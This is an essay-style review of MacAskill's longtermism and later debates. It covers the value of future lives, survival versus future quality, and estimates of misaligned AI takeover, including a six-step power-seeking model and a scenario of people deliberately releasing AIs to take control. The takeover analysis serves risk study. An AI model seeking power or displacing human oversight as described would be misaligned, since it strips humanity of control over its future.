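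Plant notes that the critical-level view is nearly the same as the total view when the level is low, but that higher levels weaken the case for longtermism. If future lives have an average wellbeing of 20, a critical level of 1 removes a twentieth of their value and a level of 20 removes all of it. At a level of 20, preventing extinction adds no value through future lives, but raising future people's wellbeing is worth as much as it is on the total view.

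Alexander refuses to leave World A. He would rather say that creating people with lives below zero is bad, and that creating people with positive but below-average lives is neutral or slightly bad. This blocks the move to World B. It also handles the case of the two children if the mild condition puts one of them below average. If both would be above average, it doesn't, because creating either child is neutral even though one would have a better life. Alexander expects problems of this kind, and if someone proves that his principles have terrible consequences in extreme cases, he will stop applying them there.

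This is more reasonable than it sounds for choices that people actually face, but it requires him to give up a premise he uses elsewhere. He has said that it would be "extra bad" for humanity to go extinct. If creating happy people isn't good, he needs another reason to think so, such as the value of what humanity has built. The case for trajectory change doesn't depend on his answer, since he can still prefer happier future people to less happy ones.

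### Whether the future will be good

Even if creating happy people is good, a longer future is good only if enough of the people in it are happy. MacAskill starts with people alive today, citing a study in which researchers asked people which parts of their day they would skip if they could. Adjusted for duration and intensity, the bad experiences cancelled out 58 per cent of the good ones. MacAskill says the true balance is probably worse, because the participants mainly lived in the United States and other rich countries. He also cites a survey in India and the United States about whether people's lives as a whole were good, and concludes that he would choose to live a randomly selected life from today's world.

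Lifland doubts that self-reports can settle the question. When he weighs his own good and bad experiences, he cannot tell whether he would prefer having both to having neither. He gives little weight to the survey of whole lives, partly because people remember the past as better than it was, and he thinks the skipping study probably missed most extreme suffering. He guesses that about 40 per cent of human lives today are worse than nothing, and that the worst suffering makes the world as a whole worse than nothing for the people in it. He still expects the future to be good, because of AI and other technology.

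The present looks worse when animal welfare is counted. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write that factory farming may have outweighed most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, and that the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago.

MacAskill's optimism depends on the future being different from the present. He argues that people often pursue good things for their own sake but rarely pursue bad things that way. They mostly cause suffering as a by-product of getting something else, such as cheap meat, and better technology may let them have it without the suffering. He concludes that a future close to the best possible is more likely than one close to the worst. The argument is good for comparing these extremes but weaker for the futures in between, because people can cause enormous suffering without wanting it.

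*Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* raises the question of whether happy lives can make up for miserable ones at all, which chapter 8 leaves out. If nothing can outweigh extreme suffering, preventing extinction could do great harm, and trajectory changes that reduce suffering would matter most. MacAskill does not go that far, but in *Better Futures* he estimates that bads such as suffering should get about four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. The skipping study found 58 units of bad experience for every 100 of good. Even the lower weight would raise the 58 to 232, making the average day bad overall. This may count some of the badness twice, since the participants had already judged how intense their experiences were. But it suggests that MacAskill's conclusion about present lives is less secure than his hope for future ones.

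### Comparing a point of survival with a point of quality

MacAskill's overall estimate, in endnote 2.22 of the book, is that civilisation's survival is worth less than 1 per cent of the best future we could feasibly achieve. Suppose the best future is worth 100, survival is worth 1 on average, and humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains 0.01 × 1, or 0.01. Raising the chance of a near-best future, given survival, by one percentage point gains about 0.9 × 0.01 × 100, or 0.9, which is about ninety times as much.

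Toby Ord is far more hopeful. He gives humanity roughly even odds of a near-best future if it avoids catastrophe over the next few centuries. On that estimate, survival is worth about 50 out of 100, and reducing extinction risk by one percentage point gains 0.5. MacAskill says this disagreement is his main reason for preferring not to speak of "existential risk". Lifland leans towards Ord, but puts the chance of the best possible future at only about 15 per cent. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill also moves towards Ord, putting the expected value of survival at 5 to 10 per cent of the best feasible future.

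| Estimate | Value of survival (best = 100) | Gain from one point less extinction risk | Gain from one point more chance of a near-best future |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 2022 | 1 | 0.01 | about 0.9 |
| MacAskill, 2025 | 5 to 10 | 0.05 to 0.1 | about 0.9 |
| Lifland | about 15 | 0.15 | about 0.9 |
| Ord | about 50 | 0.5 | about 0.9 |

The table leaves out tractability. On Ord's figures, preventing extinction is the better choice if raising survival by a point takes less than about half the resources needed to raise quality by a point. On MacAskill's figures from 2022, it would have to take about a ninetieth of the resources, and on his newer figures between a ninth and an eighteenth.

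### Why the best futures may be a narrow target

*Better Futures* turns this comparison into a research programme. MacAskill estimates the expected value of the future by multiplying two numbers. *Surviving* is the chance of getting through this century without losing nearly all of the future's value, and *Flourishing* is how good the future will be in that case, as a share of the best feasible future. If *Surviving* is 80 per cent and *Flourishing* is 10 per cent, removing every risk of catastrophe would add 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Raising *Flourishing* to 100 per cent instead would add 72 per cent, and raising it to just 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all the risk.

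The argument depends on *Flourishing* being low, and Moorhouse and MacAskill explain why it might be. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and little suffering, on a restored Earth or beyond it. They think even this world could miss out on most of the value that was possible. Its people might treat digital minds as property, or let them outvote humans and lose what was distinctively valuable about human life. The world might also be too small, or it might fill up with blissful beings who have no friendships or knowledge, which would be very good on one theory of wellbeing and very bad on another.

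In a toy model, the future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. One very low factor therefore makes the total low even if the others are high. The average future in this model scores about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034. The best feasible future scores about 0.48, so the average is about 6 or 7 per cent as good.

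They also examine which theories of value would count many different futures as nearly the best. If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value has a ceiling that applies to the whole universe, it still grows almost in proportion to the resources humanity uses, because the universe probably contains many other civilisations and humanity's share is very small.

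The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. Suppose one star system of happy life is worth half the maximum, and an equal amount of misery is equally bad. If the theory caps good and bad separately, a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars that devoted one part in 10^22 to misery would contain a whole star system of it and lose half the maximum. The target becomes wide if the theory subtracts bad from good before applying the ceiling. But then a future with a million galaxies of misery, and enough happy galaxies to balance them, would be no better than extinction, and adding one happy star system would raise its value to half the maximum, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find implausible.

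### Replies to the narrow target

People can sometimes hit a narrow target by aiming for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but people still manage to build aeroplanes. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether future people might likewise work out what is best and aim for it, and they doubt that most will. People agree today largely because health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, and they may stop agreeing once technology lets them pursue their ultimate aims directly. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful that the people who do aim for the best could trade with those who want other things. But a concentration of power could prevent such bargains, and threats could destroy much of their value.

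One could also reject the way Forethought's essays measure value. They count one future as worth a tenth of another if getting it for certain is as good as a 10 per cent chance of the better one, with extinction otherwise. So if the common-sense utopia is worth less than a tenth of the best feasible future, a 90 per cent risk of extinction for a chance at that best future is better than the utopia for certain. The essays admit that this looks bizarre, but reply that an outcome can be worth hoping for even if it would be wrong to gamble with other people's lives to get it. This means they don't have to recommend the gamble, but anyone who is sure the utopia is the better prospect still has a reason to reject the low estimate in *Flourishing*.

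Their treatment of moral uncertainty gives such a person some support. They compare two options. The cautious one has a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia, while the bold one has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. They divide their credence equally between three theories of value. One method of putting the theories on a common scale makes the bold option far worse than extinction, another makes the two options nearly equal, and a third makes the bold option much better. They have no settled way to choose between these methods.

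Another of their arguments favours quality more directly. People who prevent extinction may tend to do so in worlds with less valuable futures. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a *Flourishing* of 19 per cent, and a badly run one has a 38 per cent risk and a *Flourishing* of 1 per cent. If someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that they live in the badly run world. The expected value of the future they saved is then 1.9 per cent of the best, down from the 10 per cent they would have expected beforehand.

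MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to prioritising quality is that it is less tractable. A government can stockpile protective equipment on its own, but rules for digital minds or distant star systems may need international agreement, and few voters want them. In a supplement, he and the economist Philip Trammell guess that poor quality is a problem about 100 times larger in scale than the risk of catastrophe, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Together, these guesses favour work on quality by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Yet they conclude only that it is at least "in the same ballpark" as work on survival, so they seem not to trust these numbers much. Their main reason for hope is that work on AI takeover also looked nearly hopeless a decade ago, even to them.

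## How likely AI takeover is, and what the critics say follows

The choice between working on humanity's values and working on AI itself depends largely on whether people will be able to give advanced AI the goals they intend. If they can, the values of whoever builds it may last a very long time, so improving those values now could matter enormously. If they can't, improving human values won't change the goals of the AI systems that end up in charge.

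In a review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, the journalist Kelsey Piper adds a third possibility, that AI will not transform the world any time soon. In that case, she thinks longtermists should work on other existential risks, because without a lock-in there is little reason to expect changes in today's values to last. MacAskill's emphasis on values is therefore justified only if AGI arrives before the improved values fade and its makers can control it.

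### The credences in the endnote

In endnote 2.22, MacAskill gives his credences (personal probabilities) for this century. He gives 35 per cent to stagnation, a long period in which technological progress and economic growth slow or stop, and 30 per cent to faster-than-exponential growth, perhaps driven by AI. He gives about 3 per cent to misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend take control of civilisation from humans. He adds that most of the risk we face comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers.

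He also distinguishes takeover from extinction. Some takeovers would leave humans alive, and even if one killed everyone, AI agents would continue civilisation. He writes that the stakes are "not whether civilisation continues but which civilisation continues", and he considers it an open question how good or bad the AI agents' civilisation would be. A takeover would therefore be a trajectory change, unlike an asteroid strike that cut civilisation short.

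The less valuable someone expects a human-run future to be, the less reason they have to fear an AI takeover. If an AI-run future is worth nothing, the loss from a takeover is whatever the human-run future would have been worth. Ord estimates that at about half the value of the best feasible future, while MacAskill's 2022 estimate was less than a hundredth.

### Lifland's 35 per cent

Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group Samotsvety, thinks 3 per cent is far too low and puts the chance of takeover this century at 35 per cent. He starts from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which divides an AI catastrophe into six steps, each conditional on the ones before. The report considers AI that outperforms humans at tasks that matter for gaining power, makes plans and acts on them, and understands the world well enough to overpower people.

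| Step | What it means | Lifland's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Such AI is possible and affordable by 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | People have strong reasons to build and deploy it | 85% | 68% |
| Alignment difficulty | Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 75% | 51% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 90% | 46% |
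| Disempowerment | Humanity permanently loses power | 80% | 37% |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 35% |

On alignment, Lifland likens humanity to a child who has to hire an adult to run a company. He mainly hopes that less dangerous AI can help automate alignment research. He thinks disempowerment is likely because few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to take over completely, though a disaster on that scale might alert people in time. If AI did take over, he thinks most goals it might have would produce a world that is nearly worthless by human standards. MacAskill treats this as an open question, but Lifland thinks a misaligned takeover would have a more than 90% chance of causing extinction or something practically as bad.

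One commenter found it suspicious that six very different questions all had answers between 75 and 95 per cent. The total is sensitive to these probabilities. Lowering each by ten percentage points reduces it to 16 per cent, and an average of about 56 per cent would give MacAskill's 3 per cent. Lifland replied that long chains of probabilities tend to make estimates too low, because people hesitate to give high probabilities even when they are warranted, and because the chain leaves out other routes to the same disaster.

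Lifland admits that further thought could move his estimate to anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. But other forecasts were also above MacAskill's. Samotsvety's combined estimate for takeover by 2100 was 25 per cent. For catastrophe by 2070, Carlsmith first estimated 5 per cent and later more than 10. Two reviewers of his report gave higher figures: Daniel Kokotajlo estimated 65 per cent and Nate Soares more than 77.

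MacAskill and Lifland disagree about how soon transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) will arrive, as well as how dangerous it is. Lifland infers from the endnote that MacAskill gave it a 33 per cent chance of arriving by 2100. If so, MacAskill's chance of takeover given transformative AI was about 9 per cent, and Lifland's is about 44 per cent. On these figures, timelines account for a factor of about 2.4 in the nearly twelvefold gap between their overall takeover estimates, and views on how dangerous the technology is account for a factor of nearly 5.

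Lifland's figures still leave reason to work on values. They give a 45 per cent chance of transformative AI without a takeover, compared with 30 per cent on MacAskill's, so there is more opportunity for a lock-in by people using obedient AI. But takeover is also much more likely relative to that outcome. It is nearly four fifths as likely as the no-takeover outcome on Lifland's figures, compared with a tenth as likely on MacAskill's.

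### Stagnation

Lifland puts the chance of stagnation at 5 per cent, as does the combined forecast of five Samotsvety members, including him. Much of this disagreement is also about AI. MacAskill's figures imply a 67 per cent chance of no transformative AI, and stagnation accounts for about half of that. If MacAskill accepted Lifland's 80 per cent chance of transformative AI and kept the same proportion, his figure for stagnation would fall to about 10 per cent.

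MacAskill argues that research progress gets harder because people make the easy discoveries first. Since 1800, research effort has grown at least 500-fold, while productivity growth has stayed level or fallen. Lifland agrees that progress is getting harder, but thinks economic statistics leave out much of the internet's value and that new approaches such as deep learning open up more easy discoveries. He also expects that some countries would try human cloning or genetic enhancement if growth stalled.

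MacAskill and Lifland also disagree about how long stagnation would last. In MacAskill's example, a 90 per cent chance of two centuries and a 10 per cent chance of ten thousand years give an expected length of 1,180 years. Lifland expects about 600 years and puts the chance of ten thousand years or more below 2 per cent, because at least one country would probably restart growth long before then.

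These estimates affect what to do about AI now. In the book, MacAskill wants to keep technological progress going and says he doesn't know whether speeding up AI would be good, since faster AI could prevent stagnation. Lifland thinks general technological progress is roughly neutral and speeding up AI is bad.

### A book out of step with its movement

Piper says most longtermists are much more pessimistic than MacAskill about keeping control of AI. She says current training methods give systems goals that nobody directly programmed and nobody can properly evaluate, which becomes more dangerous as the systems gain power. Longtermists therefore mostly work on preventing extinction, through AI safety and biosecurity. That work is difficult, but it includes concrete tasks such as designing better protective equipment and monitoring wastewater for new diseases. It is far harder to tell whether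 a moral campaign will still be doing good in a thousand years.

MacAskill may be right even if most of his colleagues disagree. Piper's objection to his use of history is better. She says he often settles for showing that somebody once changed the distant future, without asking how many people tried and failed, or founded institutions that later abandoned their values. His advice to vote, be a "moral weirdo" and pursue a career in effective altruism seems to her only loosely connected to the rare successes he describes.

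MacAskill replied in online comments to the complaint about priorities. He said he had written chapters 2 to 7 for readers who think it crazy to suppose that anyone can improve the long-term future. He said that ranking the ways to improve it would have taken several more books, including one on AI risk alone, and that the ranking might soon have gone out of date. He also cited message testing in which the educated public responded about equally well to longtermism and existential risk but less well to AI risk. He added that, like the typical person working on existential risk, he thought the large majority of that risk came from AI.

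That last remark is hard to reconcile with an endnote that attributes most of the risk to great-power conflict, unless he expected such conflict to cause harm mainly through AI. The other replies explain why the book contains little about priorities, but they do not defend the 3 per cent estimate. Lifland worried that readers would feel misled when they joined the movement and found that AI was its top priority. One commenter countered that a gentler book could make governments more receptive when they have to make decisions about AI. MacAskill called Lifland's review an excellent example of constructive criticism but said he was too busy to respond in full.

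### Whose future longtermists want to protect

Critics outside the movement object to the goal itself. Émile Torres argues that longtermists care most about "earth-originating intelligent life" fulfilling its potential, and that this might involve replacing humanity with a "posthuman" species and filling computer simulations with conscious beings. The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) says that the radiant future MacAskill championed in the book belongs to humans' "digital descendants", who would live for billions of years and colonise the galaxies.

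The book's opening case doesn't depend on any of this, because its eighty trillion future people are ordinary humans. The objection is stronger against *Better Futures*, which argues that humanity can miss most of the possible value by staying in one galaxy.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, describes a more specific fear in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). Total utilitarians want to maximise the sum of wellbeing, no matter who has it. If AIs could feel, and could turn resources into happiness more efficiently than humans, the theory would imply giving them everything. Hendrycks allows that utilitarians at AI companies may not want humans to die out. But he worries that, if they believed AIs would govern better, they might respond to a public vote to keep humans in charge by releasing AIs able to take control, accepting some risk of extinction. He cites a guess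 by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior.

Hendrycks doesn't discuss *What We Owe the Future* and names MacAskill only once, as a co-founder of effective altruism who was married to Amanda Askell of Anthropic. He spends more time on people connected with Forethought, where MacAskill works. Matthew Adelstein, who has worked there, wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs", and Tom Davidson has written that human takeover might be worse than AI takeover. Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy.

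Some readers of the essay replied that a misaligned AI would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, so even someone who wanted a universe of happy AIs would have to solve alignment first. That is a good reason for utilitarians to fear an accidental takeover, but it doesn't answer Hendrycks's case, in which people deliberately release AIs that share their values. Another reply was that an unwelcome conclusion does not refute impartiality, since slave owners would have found impartiality unwelcome too.

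Hendrycks would have had a stronger case against Forethought's way of measuring value, which can favour gambling with extinction, though the essays that use it don't recommend the gamble. MacAskill has also argued against aiming for any particular utopia. He thinks nobody knows enough about the best possible future to aim directly at it, according to the summary of *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview recorded in February 2026. That view gives him little reason to risk everyone's lives for a universe of blissful AIs.

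### What MacAskill thinks now

MacAskill has changed his mind much more about when advanced AI might arrive than about how likely it is to take over. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He used to rely on long-run trends, which make it look very unlikely that we live at a crucial moment, but then noticed that people who reasoned in detail about how things worked had made better predictions about the coronavirus, solar power and AI. But he put existential risk from AI at only 1 to 10 per cent, and called himself one of the more optimistic people who worry about it.

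That range includes his old 3 per cent, though existential risk from AI may cover more than takeover. His 2022 figures implied a 9 per cent risk if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, as in the Metaculus forecast he cites elsewhere, the total risk would be about 8 per cent. So unless his current estimate is near the top of his range, he has become more optimistic about what happens once AGI exists.

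His optimism caused a dispute later in 2025 over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI would predictably kill everyone and call for a global halt. MacAskill called takeover risk "enormously important" but found their arguments disappointing. He recommended many technical and political measures at once, including preparing to slow an intelligence explosion. Their colleague Rob Bensinger had thought MacAskill was content to let the companies carry on, which MacAskill denied. Another critic asked why anyone should be confident that such measures would be enough, and doubted that they would bring the risk below 50 per cent. MacAskill could fairly reply that the measures may be worth taking even if they might not suffice, but the critic's doubt also counts against any confident estimate as low as 3 per cent.

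In the same exchange, MacAskill said he went back and forth on the question, which he had left open in the book, but leaned towards thinking that speeding up AI now would be mildly good. An intelligence explosion that began sooner would have less computing power available and might unfold more slowly, and people would start paying attention earlier. He could hold this view and still want to slow the explosion itself, though the view requires a good deal of faith that people will use the extra warning.

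The stagnation forecast has aged worst. If AGI has a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100 and stagnation still accounts for about half of the remaining 10 per cent, the probability of stagnation is about 5 per cent, the same as Lifland's estimate. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months and called for cooperation to "pace" the frontier. That call to slow AI down suggests that the technology is not stagnating, but the endnote's forecast is about economic growth over a whole century. In the 2025 interview, MacAskill also said that the best argument for a long delay was that societies might choose one, as they did with human cloning.

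The takeover forecast is harder to judge, since an event with a 3 per cent chance usually doesn't happen. It looks low compared with the estimates of people who work on AI. Franzen also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. That is more than three times MacAskill's figure, for a narrower outcome and a much shorter period. Hubinger might be unusually worried, but *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

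MacAskill now works on what he calls AGI preparedness. He told 80,000 Hours that he focuses on problems other than misalignment mainly because they get less attention, and that even some people who put the chance of AI takeover at 70 per cent support this work. He thinks the risk of a small group of humans seizing power is about as important as the risk of AI takeover. By February 2026 he was arguing that a coalition of democracies would be safer than any single actor building superintelligence. In *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, an October 2026 podcast episode from Forethought, he and Mia Taylor discuss how donors could pay for AI labour during an intelligence explosion, and why donors should consider letting others do much of their giving for them.

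He also worries about the speed of change. In the 2025 interview he imagined the century from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years, with three months between the start of the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima, and a Cuban missile crisis lasting little more than a day. The scientist Michael Nielsen similarly imagines all the technological dangers of the twentieth century arriving in 1901, with an equally difficult set following every year. Nielsen thinks it makes no difference whether humans or out-of-control machines wield the new power, so giving AI the intended goals would not be enough to make the world safe. The blogger nescio13, a critic of longtermism, largely agrees with Nielsen in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future* (2026), but points out that societies have managed several such dangers at once before, and doubts only whether there is enough time and leadership to do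 it again.
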